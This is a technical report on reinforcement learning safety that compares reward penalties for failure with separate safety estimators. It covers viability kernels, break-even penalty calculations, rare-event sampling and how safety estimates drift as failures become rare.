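# Classification versus cumulative reward for learning to detect rare unsafe states

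## What a safety estimator has to predict

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Engineers use it to train robots, driving software and game players. A safety estimator is a learned function that scores how unsafe a state or an action is, so that the agent or its operator can respond before the agent does damage. Such a function is hard to learn because failures are usually rare in the data. A designer can add a large penalty for failure to the ordinary reward and estimate danger from the cumulative reward that the agent already learns to maximise. Or the designer can train a second function to predict only whether failure will follow, how likely it is, or how close the system will come to it. Both approaches use the same small body of mathematics.

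### States, rewards and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at every step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. A car's state must therefore include speed as well as position, because position alone doesn't show whether a car one metre from a wall is parked or racing. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. An episode is one run, which ends if the system reaches a terminal state such as a crash, though some tasks have no end.

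The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of rewards from a state onwards, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when the task never ends, and it gives more weight to rewards that come sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). We can also read γ as the chance that the interaction continues for another step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 plans as if it had about 100 steps left. The choice of γ matters for safety because it also determines how much a distant failure counts in any discounted estimate.

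A value function gives the expected return from each state under a stated policy. A close relative, the Q-function, gives the expected return from a state when the agent takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards, which is the form one needs for comparing actions. Both satisfy a Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For a fixed policy it reads

V(s) = expected value of [ r + γV(s′) ]

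where s′ is the next state. For the best policy, a maximum over actions takes the place of the average over the policy's own choices. The equation turns a sum over an endless future into a relation between neighbouring states, and nearly everything that follows depends on that.

### Bootstrapping, and why it settles

Monte Carlo estimation learns a value function by running the policy to the end of the episode, adding up the rewards and averaging over many runs. It is simple, but the sums are noisy and the agent can't update its estimate until the episode ends. Bootstrapping avoids the wait. The agent takes one step, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and moves its estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is its current estimate of the next state's value.

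Murphy works through a corridor of three ordinary states with a reward of 1 for stepping off one end, a discount factor of 0.9 and initial estimates of zero. In the first episode, only the estimate for moving towards the goal from the state beside it changes, rising to 1. In the second, the middle state's estimate rises to 0.9, the discounted value of its neighbour's, and in the third the far state's rises to 0.81. An event at the end of an episode thus affects earlier states one step at a time, and the effect of a crash would spread back just as slowly.

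The Bellman update trains estimates on other estimates, but repeating it still converges. Suppose two value functions differ by at most d at any state, and we apply the update to both at every state. The immediate rewards are the same for both, so they cancel, leaving γ times the difference in the values of next states, which is at most γd. Since γ is below 1, the update is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to the same answer from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps through the states cut the error to one per cent of its initial size.

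At γ = 1, the argument shows only that the disagreement does not grow. For example, in a state where the agent can stay forever at zero reward, the equation becomes V = V, which every number solves. This matters for safety because the most natural question about danger, whether failure will ever happen, involves no discounting. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study the yes-or-no version of that question and find that its Bellman equation has several solutions, including one that marks every state and action as unsafe.

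Contraction also assumes exact updates, and a neural network that generalises between states can break it. Murphy describes a well-known counterexample with seven states in which every reward is zero, so the true value function is zero everywhere. The approximator could represent this function exactly by setting all its weights to zero, but bootstrapping on data from a different policy makes the weights diverge. Safety estimators often use neural networks to learn from logs of another policy's behaviour, so they risk the same divergence.

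### Failed, doomed and viable

A failure state is one in which the harm has already happened, such as a car having hit a wall. In a doomed state, the harm has not happened yet, but no choice of actions can prevent it. Castellano and colleagues give the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is still intact, but it will hit the wall in about 22 milliseconds, and stopping in time would take a deceleration of roughly 100 times gravity, which no brakes provide.

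The states that are neither failed nor doomed form the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some policy avoids failure forever. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. The ship has five states, numbered from highest to lowest, and the pilot can use either of two thruster levels or let the ship fall. In state 5 the ship has crashed. In state 4 it is still flying, but a crash is unavoidable. States 1, 2 and 3 form the viability kernel, but in state 3 only one action keeps the ship from being lost, and no action takes it back up to state 2.

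*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system can stay inside the kernel indefinitely but fails within finite time once it leaves. The last chance to prevent failure therefore comes before the system leaves the kernel, possibly long before anything looks wrong. An estimator that has learned only to recognise crashes would label the car at one metre safe because it has not crashed yet, so it could not warn the driver in time.

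The meaning of "safe" varies between papers, which can mislead readers. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, follow viability theory in calling every state outside the failure set "safe", and note that some safe states inevitably lead to failure. In this report, those states count as unsafe.

Defining an unsafe state is harder when outcomes are random. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) keeps a strict definition, in which a state is safe only if some policy avoids failure at all times with probability one. Eisele and colleagues assume random disturbances of unbounded size, which make any guarantee over an infinite future impossible, so they require only a policy that avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Under their definition, a state is unsafe if the probability of failure within T steps exceeds δ even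 under the best policy, so which states count as unsafe depends on the choice of δ and T.

### Safe under which policy?

A training label of "safe" or "unsafe" may refer to whether a constraint holds now, whether a particular policy would keep it satisfied forever from this state, or whether some policy could, even if the agent's current one does not. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these three meanings. The region that any one policy keeps safe always lies inside the region that the best policy could keep safe.

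Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the last two in terms of probability. For a policy π, let

F^π(s) = the probability of ever entering a failure state from s under π

and let F*(s) be the lowest value of this that policies can achieve. The viability kernel is the set of states where F* is zero. The gap between the two functions can be enormous. In state 3 of the spaceship example F* is zero, because one action is safe and the pilot can repeat it. A pilot who picked among the three actions at random would leave the kernel with probability two thirds at each step, and F^π for that pilot is 1.

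The present-state label and the best-policy label are the two ends of a scale. Wang and Zhang start with the states that are not failures now, then repeatedly remove every state from which no action is certain to lead back into the remaining set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which some policy can stay safe for k more steps. Under mild conditions, the sets shrink to the viability kernel. In the spaceship example, the first round removes state 4 and later rounds change nothing.

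This affects how to label logged data. A crash shows that the policy in charge failed from the states leading up to it, but not that failure was unavoidable from those states, since a better driver might have braked. A safe stretch is stronger evidence. If the world is deterministic, k steps without failure prove that k safe steps were possible, and Wang and Zhang use such stretches to avoid wrongly excluding states. If the world is stochastic, the evidence is weaker because the driver may have been lucky.

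Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, evaluates the best policy against the worst disturbance possible within given bounds. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, note that guarding against the worst case can produce overly conservative solutions, and that random disturbances are often a more reasonable assumption.

### What the estimate is for

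The right label depends on what happens when the score is bad. One common use of the score is to block actions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a safety filter as having a monitor that scores the state and the intended action, a fallback policy that supplies safer actions, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. Wang and Zhang let an action through if its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise use a cost-based fallback to choose among candidate actions. Eisele and colleagues train a filter that replaces a rejected action with the nearest one it accepts, both during and after learning. They report at least a hundredfold fewer failures during training than established methods on a pole-balancing cart and a simulated walker.

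The estimate can also shape the policy. Yang and colleagues train their agent to maximise return inside the region its current policy keeps safe and to reduce danger outside it, so that the region grows during training. Here the estimate must describe the current policy, so it goes out of date whenever that policy changes.

The score may instead raise an alarm. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the controller plans so that it always has a fallback strategy that reaches a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. A warning that the perception system has become unreliable triggers that strategy. An alarm must come early enough for the system to respond. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists several requirements for safe switching, including a region from which recovery is justified and enough warning to cover delays in sensing and switching.

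For blocking and for alarms, then, the estimator should often predict whether the installed fallback can still rescue the system, rather than whether the best conceivable policy could. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) observes that a weak fallback forces the filter to intervene often and confines the system to a smaller set of states. If labels assumed the best policy, states from which only an expert could recover would be marked safe, and a less capable fallback would then have to take over.

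### Two routes, and the choice of estimator

A small example shows how the approaches differ. At every step, an agent chooses between two routes. The safe route gives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely. The risky route gives a reward of 1.1 per step, but each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. Failure carries no penalty yet, so the agent loses only the reward it would have collected afterwards.

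Before any failure, the present-state label is "safe", and so is the best-policy label, because the agent can keep to the safe route. But an agent that always takes the risky route will eventually fail. A score for the state alone cannot distinguish the routes, so the estimator has to score actions, or at least be defined for a stated policy. Whether a single risky step counts as unsafe depends on whether the acceptable probability of failure is above or below 1 in 10,000.

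The simplest approach is to use one value function for both the task and safety, by subtracting a penalty for failure from the task reward and training the agent to maximise the result. Massiani and colleagues prove that for deterministic systems there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal behaviour both safe and best at the task, but finding its size is a separate problem. The case for a separate estimator is that predicting danger is different from predicting reward. An estimate of danger alone does not change when the task reward does, and a designer can use it to screen the actions of any policy.

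A separate safety estimator may be a value function rather than a classifier. One example in Yang and colleagues is a discounted sum that counts each constraint violation as 1 and everything else as 0. The main question is therefore whether the agent's single estimate of future reward can also reliably signal rare danger, or whether danger needs an estimator with its own training signal.

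## How rare penalties get lost among ordinary rewards

An agent trained with a large penalty for failure may still take the risk, for three reasons. Taking the risk may score higher under the objective even with the penalty included. Avoiding the risk may score higher, but the agent's estimate may be wrong, usually because it has seen few failures. Or the estimate may once have been right but become inaccurate after the agent stopped failing. The behaviour looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ, because more data corrects a poor estimate but not a bad objective.

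### When the objective favours the risk

In the two-route example, the safe route is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If a failure, which has probability 0.0001 per step, now costs a penalty C, the value V of the risky route satisfies

V = 1.1 − 0.0001C + 0.99 × 0.9999 × V

which gives

V = (1.1 − 0.0001C) / 0.010099

The risky route is worth 108.9 with no penalty and 104.0 with a penalty of 500, compared with 100 for the safe route. The two routes are equal at a penalty of about 901. Below that, an agent that maximises return perfectly takes the risky route, even though its probability of failing over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A designer might well consider a penalty of 900 huge, since it is nine times the safe route's discounted return.

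The figure of 901 has a simple origin. The risky route gains 0.1 per step and fails once in 10,000 steps, so a failure has to cost 1,000 to cancel the gain. Failing already costs the agent 99, because the episode ends and it loses the future it could have had on the safe route. The penalty has to supply the rest:

break-even penalty = (extra reward per step ÷ failure probability per step) − γ × (value of carrying on safely)

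If the failure rate were one in a million, the break-even penalty would be 99,901. The discount factor matters just as much. At γ = 0.999, carrying on safely is worth 1,000, so losing the future reward accounts for 999 of the required 1,000, and a penalty of about 1 is enough. A penalty that works under one discount factor can therefore be hundreds of times too small under another. The designer would also need to know the failure rate in advance to calculate the break-even penalty.

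A separate safety estimator removes this effect only if it restricts what the agent may do. The estimated probability of failure over 1,000 steps would be 9.5% for the risky route and zero for the safe one, so a limit of 1% would exclude the risky route however high its reward. If the designer instead multiplies a discounted estimate of danger by C and subtracts it from the task return, the agent maximises the same sum as before and the break-even point is still 901.

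### When the agent has seen too few failures

If the penalty is raised to 1,000, the risky route is worth 99.0 and the safe one 100, so the objective correctly favours the safe route. But the agent has to learn this one per cent difference from experience.

The chance of seeing no failure in n risky steps is 0.9999ⁿ, so an agent needs about 30,000 steps on the risky route for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Until it sees one, the route's value estimated from its data is 110. A single failure also gives a poor estimate of the failure rate. The relative error of a rate estimated from k failures is roughly 1/√k, so estimating the rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures, or a million risky steps.

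Sampled returns mislead the agent even after failures appear. If the route fails after T earlier steps, the return is 110 − 1,108.9 × 0.99ᵀ, so a failure after 500 steps lowers the return by only about 7, while an immediate one produces a return of about −999. About 95% of sampled returns are above 100, better than the safe route, although the average is worse. The standard deviation of a single return is about 78, while the average returns of the two routes differ by only 1. The agent would have to average about 25,000 independent returns to reduce the standard error to half that difference.

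A larger penalty helps here. At C = 10,000, the gap grows to 90 and the standard deviation to about 700, so about 250 returns would be enough. But the agent still needs the same 30,000 transitions to see its first failure, and a neural network must fit values ranging from 110 down to −10,000.

A network that trains on small batches has trouble fitting such values. About one in 40 batches of 256 risky transitions contains a failure. The other 39 push the estimate up towards 110. When a batch does contain a failure and the penalty is 1,000, the target for that transition is near −999 while the rest are near 99, and under a squared-error loss it can outweigh the other 255 together. The estimate drops sharply, then slowly rises again. Engineers often cap the size of updates to keep training stable, but the cap shrinks the corrections that carry the penalty.

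Approximation error can also hide the penalty. A network accurate to within 1% of a value near 100 can be wrong by 1, which is the whole gap between the two routes. A separate estimator of the penalty helps most with this problem. The expected discounted penalty is −9.9 on the risky route and 0 on the safe one, so a 1% error does not obscure which route is more dangerous. The estimator still needs the 30,000 transitions, because changing the targets does not make failures more frequent.

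### A driving planner with two value functions

Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, split a value function for a similar reason. Their system, LeTS-Drive, steers a simulated car through dense, unregulated traffic. A planner searches a tree of possible futures, and a neural network estimates the value of the branches the planner has no time to explore. The penalty for a collision at v metres per second is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), or 36,500 at the car's top speed of 6 metres per second. The penalty is 4 for a step spent standing still, 4 for a lane change and 0.1 for braking.

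Cai and Hsu found this reward good enough for planning but "particularly problematic for value learning", because the value changes drastically close to a collision. They therefore divided the reward into a driving part R_s and a collision part R_c. At each point in the tree, the planner chooses the action a* with the highest total value, then updates both parts under that action:

V_s(b) = R_s(b, a*) + γ × expected V_s(b′)

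V_c(b) = R_c(b, a*) + γ × expected V_c(b′)

Here b is the planner's belief, a probability distribution over where the other road users are and what they intend, and b′ is the belief one step later. Both parts use the same action, so they add up exactly to the original value. If each part used its own best action, V_s would be the value of driving recklessly and V_c the value of never setting off, and their sum would not be the value of any single way of driving.

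The network predicts each part in two stages, using a mask for whether the part is zero and a size for when it is not. For collisions, the mask amounts to a yes-or-no prediction of whether any collision penalty lies ahead, so this value function contains a classifier. Because the labels come from the tree search rather than actual crashes, a moment that passed without harm can still get a non-zero collision label if some of the planner's simulated futures ended in a collision. This eases the shortage of failures, which splitting alone would not do.

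Cai and Hsu never ran the system without the split, so its contribution is unknown. They did compare the whole system with the same planner without learning. The two versions that kept learning from the planner had near misses in 0.57% and 0.66% of time steps, against 1.00% for the planner alone, but they also drove more slowly, at 2.74 and 3.00 metres per second against 3.53. *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier version of the system that used the same collision penalty with a single value network, but it drove only among pedestrians, so the results aren't comparable. The case for the split therefore rests on the argument about smoothness. The planner still maximises the total, so the split cannot correct an objective that favours the risk.

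In one variant of the system, which learned its policy by reinforcement learning, Cai and Hsu replaced the collision penalty because of its scale and sparsity. The new penalty was 1/(9t²), where t is the estimated number of seconds to a collision. It gives a signal at every step and reaches about 1 at a third of a second, their threshold for a near miss. But a penalty frequent enough to learn from can obscure the rewards for the task. An agent trained with this penalty and without the planner's help became very conservative, which Cai and Hsu attributed to frequent penalties hiding the benefit of speeding up.

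### Sampling failures more often

If failures are too rare to learn from, a simulator can produce more of them. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, showed how to do this without distorting the value function. They used importance sampling, which draws events from an altered distribution and weights each sample by its true probability divided by its altered one. If the simulator makes a 1-in-10,000 event happen on one step in 100, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.01 and each ordinary step a weight slightly above 1. The expected value stays the same, but the learner trains on a hundred times as many failures. Their algorithm also adjusts the altered rate as it learns, sampling rare events in proportion to their contribution to a state's value.

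The first test of the new algorithm used small random environments in which an event with a probability of 0.001 carried a reward averaging 10,000. Ordinary bootstrapping was given 2,300 steps for each step of the new algorithm, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event, but still estimated the value less accurately. The second test used a telecommunications network linking ten cities, in which each link failed about once in 1,460 days and undelivered traffic incurred a heavy penalty. The new algorithm settled on making each link fail about once every 54 days, and its estimate converged quickly. Ordinary bootstrapping was noisy and slow but reached the same value on longer runs.

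The designer must know the true probability of the event and be able to change it in the simulator. The event also must not depend on what the agent does, which rules out a crash caused by the agent's own driving but allows a severed cable.

The two-route example also suggests that importance sampling works better on the penalty alone than on the combined return. With C = 1,000 and correct value estimates, the one-step target for the risky route has a standard deviation of about 11. Changing the simulator's failure rate and reweighting the targets lowers this to about 6 at best, because the target is strongly negative on failure and positive otherwise, and no positive weights can make the two equal. For the penalty alone, every target is negative. If the simulator produces failures on about 1% of steps, each weighted target is −9.9 whether or not that step fails, so there is no noise. Finding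 this rate requires already knowing the value being estimated, so a real learner can only approach it. Even so, the reduction in noise is a reason to estimate the penalty separately, regardless of how smooth the value function is.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, gave the general problem its name. The events that matter are so infrequent that most of the data contain very little information about them. Their theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts a network's weights, which the learner estimates by averaging over samples. Suppose critical events make up a fraction p of the samples, and ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, only noise. Setting every ordinary contribution to zero then leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If contributions from critical and ordinary samples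 also have the same typical squared size, then

variance using all samples ≥ (1/p) × variance using critical samples only

When one sample in a million is critical, the ordinary data multiply the variance by at least a million. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in rarity, but they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale. In terms of p, the fraction of samples that are critical, the factor is 1/p.

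The first assumption does not hold for an agent that learns from one combined reward, because it learns the task from ordinary steps. It is more plausible for a learner concerned only with danger, but even that learner needs more than crash data. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, that the critical set should include near misses and leave out the early part of a crash trajectory, before anything was wrong.

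Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to make a simulated self-driving car crash by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to it. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress from the start. The dense version discarded the states that a criticality score rated harmless, 99.3% of all steps, and joined up the rest, so that the reward for a crash passed straight from one critical state to the one before it. This version learned to cause crashes. The two versions differed only in their data, so the experiment shows fairly directly that ordinary data can obscure a rare signal. But the method needs a rough estimate of danger before training can begin. Here that estimate was the criticality score, which approximated the chance of a crash within a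 short time, such as one second, and erred toward keeping too many states rather than too few.

They then combined dense learning with importance sampling to measure how often a self-driving car crashes. In natural simulated traffic on a two-lane highway, the car crashed at a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per 400-metre test. Among vehicles trained to provoke crashes at selected moments, the rate rose to 3.21 × 10⁻³, and reweighting those crashes recovered the natural rate. The number of tests needed for a given precision fell from 190 million to about 91,000, a factor of 2,100. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent, but the unequal weights made the reduction in tests roughly ten times smaller than that. When the provoking vehicles instead trained on data from their own current policy, the estimated crash rate was too low, which made the car appear safer than it was.

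All this is harder in high-dimensional problems. In the preprint, Liu and Feng note that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most such tests have covered short scenes with few road users. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that rare-event simulators commonly rely on simplified random models or coarse variables, which makes them somewhat less realistic. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) still presents the curse of rarity as a major obstacle to fully autonomous driving.

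### Separate estimators inherit the scarcity

Liu and Feng's theorem also covers supervised learning, so it applies to classifiers. They say the imbalance in safety-critical perception tasks is often more than a million to one, while the usual remedies work for imbalances of less than a thousand to one.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, faced class imbalances above 10,000 to one, even though their estimator had no task reward to learn. They filter out the obviously safe samples, train a classifier on the rest, and then refine its last layers by Q-learning on episodes that ended in failure, with a reward of 1 for the failure. On a simulated lunar lander and a walking robot, they report fewer missed and false alarms than with standard methods. The Q-learning stage calls for some caution because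 every state in the selected episodes leads to failure, so the data cannot be used to estimate how often the same state ends well. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps before the failure gets a target of about 0.90, even if 999 visits in 1,000 end safely. Importance sampling would correct for that selection with a weight, but this stage uses none.

*ScenePilot* (2026) describes a separate risk network that learns by bootstrapping and scores each moment of driving between 0 and 1. Collisions were too rare in normal traffic, so a second policy generated dangerous encounters over 400,000 training steps, and the risk signal included a term for closeness as well as one for collisions.

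Better data also help an agent that has no separate estimator. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), driving policies trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.65% of tests. Training against adversarial traffic reduced this to 15.95%, and choosing the adversarial scenarios by how much the policy could learn from them reduced it to 11.80%. So if a classifier is trained on a balanced set of failures and a value function is trained on the raw stream of experience, the classifier may perform better entirely because of its data.

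### When the network forgets

A table of values keeps each entry until the agent visits that state again. A neural network stores all its estimates in shared weights, so training on some states can alter the estimates for others. Suppose an agent trains on its latest million transitions and fails once in 10,000 steps. Its memory then holds about 100 failures. If it improves until it fails once in a million steps, the memory will soon hold about one, and more than a third of the time it will hold none. When it holds none, the updates fit only safe behaviour and nothing corrects the estimates for states near the danger. Those estimates can drift upwards until the agent takes the risk again, fails, and has to relearn to avoid it. Liu and Feng similarly point out that as a system becomes safer, it has fewer dangerous events to learn from.

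One defence is to choose where training episodes begin. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that regularly tests the agent from stored states and concentrates training on those where it falls furthest short of the best performance seen nearby. The method also keeps training the agent from the task's original starting states so that the network does not forget them. On one simulated racetrack, the agent reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that also restarts from stored states, and 0.50 for ordinary deep Q-learning. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reduced forgetting, because restarts also take the agent to places it would otherwise rarely reach.

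A separate safety estimator drifts in the same way if it learns from the same rolling memory, but it can also be given a permanent store of failures to train on, as in the intrinsic fear method. Old failures remain useful if the label marks states from which failure is unavoidable, because that label stays correct whatever the agent learns. If the label is the current policy's probability of failure, a crash under an early, unskilled policy is only weak evidence.

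## Whether a large enough penalty solves the problem

The failures described so far came from too small a penalty or too poor an estimate, and neither rules out a single objective in principle. A single objective needs no second network or threshold, and works with any standard algorithm that maximises return. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) adds that a separate cost function can be as hard to design as a good reward.

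### Why a finite penalty is enough in a deterministic world

Massiani and colleagues give the strongest argument for this approach. Their finite-penalty theorem for deterministic systems holds for every penalty above some level p* and for every policy that maximises the penalised return, from every state in the viability kernel. In theory, a designer who doesn't know p* can therefore pick a very large penalty.

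The proof compares what happens inside and outside the kernel. A policy that stays inside never fails, so it never pays the penalty, and its return is the same whatever the penalty p. A policy that leaves must eventually fail. Let T be the longest time for which any choice of actions can delay failure from a doomed state, and let R be the highest reward available there. Then

value of a doomed state ≤ R × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) − γ^T × p

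The first term is the most the agent could collect before it fails, and the second is the penalty after the longest possible delay. Raising p lowers this upper bound without limit. Values inside the kernel have a fixed lower limit, because rewards are bounded and the agent can always choose a policy that avoids the penalty. When p is large enough, the value of leaving the kernel is therefore lower than any value inside it.

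The theorem requires T to be finite. This is always true when there are finitely many states, but T can be infinite in smooth physical models. Massiani and colleagues mention a standard model of walking in which a fall can be unavoidable and yet take infinitely many steps. They consider a finite T more realistic because real walkers fall sooner. The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the exact optimum.

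The size of p* depends heavily on the task reward. In one example, a simulated satellite must hold a position without crashing or drifting out of radio range, and the discount factor is 0.6. If the agent gets a reward of 1 at the target state and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero works, since a satellite that reaches the target and stays there has not failed. Designers often prefer a denser reward that guides learning. If the reward is 1 anywhere near the target position, at any speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the agent can collect reward while flying towards a crash. If the reward is instead reduced for high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to be 136.

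### The number of steps before failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a bound that is easier to calculate. They assume that once the agent makes a fatal mistake, failure follows within H* steps. For a car, H* is roughly the time it takes to brake to a stop. After failure, the agent pays C at every step for ever. At best, then, an agent that makes the mistake earns the maximum reward r_max for H* steps and −C from then on. At worst, an agent that stays safe earns the minimum reward r_min for ever. The safe agent comes out ahead if

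C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

A charge of C at every step is worth the same as a single payment of C / (1 − γ) at the moment of failure. With rewards between 0 and 1, the single payment has to exceed these amounts:

| Steps from mistake to failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.7 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 1,930 | 65.3 |
| 100 | 376,000 | 173 |

The highest possible return is 10 in the first column and 100 in the second. A far-sighted agent therefore needs only a modest penalty, while a short-sighted one may need a penalty tens of thousands of times its best return. The delay between the mistake and the crash matters because the agent discounts the penalty by γ at every step in between. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one, but a designer who could recognise the earlier state would already have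 a safety estimator.

Adding a constant to every reward also changes how large the penalty must be. If rewards run from 1 to 2, with γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, the bound is negative and no penalty is needed, because the agent already loses so much future reward by failing. Thomas and colleagues removed the usual bonus for staying upright from three of their four test tasks so that the task reward would not already include the safety objective.

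Their algorithm learns a model of the dynamics, simulates 10 steps ahead from states it has visited, and sets C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. On four simulated robots, it had far fewer failures than several other methods, including some with separate safety critics, and matched or beat their returns. This is evidence for the single objective, but the other methods learned without a model of the dynamics, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison is with the same kind of model-based learner without a penalty, which learned about as efficiently but failed more often.

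### Estimating the penalty from experience

Nangue Tasse and colleagues drop the assumption of determinism. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state, which may be well above zero. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode eventually ends, and they replace the reward for an unsafe ending with

the smaller of R_MIN and (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D / C

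Here R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards, and D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy that ends it. C now stands for controllability, which measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is defined as the smallest difference in that chance between any two policies. Taken literally, this is zero whenever two policies are equally safe, so the formula makes sense only if C is the smallest difference above zero.

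The formula divides the gain from taking more risk by the added chance of failure, as in the calculation of the break-even penalty of 901 in the two-route example. The gain is at most (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D, and the added chance is at least C somewhere. With rewards between −0.1 and 1 and a diameter of 20, the formula gives −22 if C is 1, and −2,200 if the choice of policy changes the risk by only one percentage point.

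The formula is best read as giving a penalty that is large enough but may be larger than necessary. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any penalty smaller than this makes the optimal policy unsafe, but there are counterexamples. With rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a penalty of −1, yet an agent one step from both a goal worth 1 and a fire worth −0.5 will choose the goal.

Neither D nor C is practical to measure in a large environment, so the algorithm bases the penalty on the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far, which amounts to setting C to 1. In a random environment, this penalty can start far too low. Each accident lowers the agent's value estimates, which raises the penalty. The penalty adapts without a human designer, but only as fast as the agent has accidents, which is a serious drawback when failures are rare.

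The experiments support the basic trade-off. In a small grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when the researchers made the agent's actions less reliable. In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. An ordinary learner often collided, as did two methods that limit a separate cost. Adding the learned penalty to the ordinary learner made it collide far less often, averaged over 10 runs, but also lowered its return. The method applies only to failures that end the episode.

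### When no policy is perfectly safe

Random outcomes weaken the theorem to varying degrees. They weaken it least when some policy is still perfectly safe, as in the two-route example. A finite penalty then works as long as the agent can't choose ever smaller risks for the same extra reward.

Choosing a penalty is harder when even the most cautious policy sometimes fails, because every policy then incurs the penalty occasionally and a larger one is no longer harmless. Suppose that at each step a vehicle receives a reward of 1 for driving, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, or 0 for staying parked, with a one-in-ten-million chance that something fatally hits it. With γ = 0.99, any penalty above about 1.1 million keeps the vehicle parked permanently. The designer has to find a penalty large enough to stop reckless driving but small enough to allow careful driving. Massiani and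 colleagues expect penalties to harm task performance in such systems.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their bound to random dynamics, but the condition they derive can't be met. They call an action irrecoverable if its lowest achievable failure probability is at least p, and assume that such an action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The bound on the penalty C has qγ^H − p in its denominator, which must be positive, but they also note that q cannot exceed p, which makes it negative. The argument could be repaired if actions fell into two well-separated groups, some nearly safe and the rest very dangerous, but many real risks vary smoothly, as the risk of a car crash does with speed.

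A designer also can't use a penalty to specify a tolerated level of risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-state system in which one action is safe and earns nothing, and the other earns 1 and leads to failure. With a discount factor of 0.1 and an allowed discounted risk of 0.01, the best permitted policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1. But the agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability gives the same return, so the agent has no reason to choose 0.1. Similarly, in the two-route example, a designer who accepts a 1% chance of failure over 1,000 steps could let the agent use the risky route for about 100 of them, but no penalty makes that the uniquely best behaviour.

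### When the agent can't find the optimum

Practical algorithms depart from the theorem even in deterministic systems. Soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that Thomas and colleagues build on, rewards the agent for keeping its choices random as well as for doing the task, so every action keeps some probability, including fatal ones. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty then reproduces the constrained solution exactly. But when the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state is the same as the constrained policy's. An engineer can therefore train with randomness and remove it at deployment by always choosing the most probable action, at least if the network has learned the correct values.

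That last condition leaves a gap in the theory. The proof treats values inside and outside the kernel as independent, so an enormous penalty on one side does not change values on the other. A neural network's shared weights remove that independence. Massiani and colleagues say their analysis no longer holds in this case and leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety.

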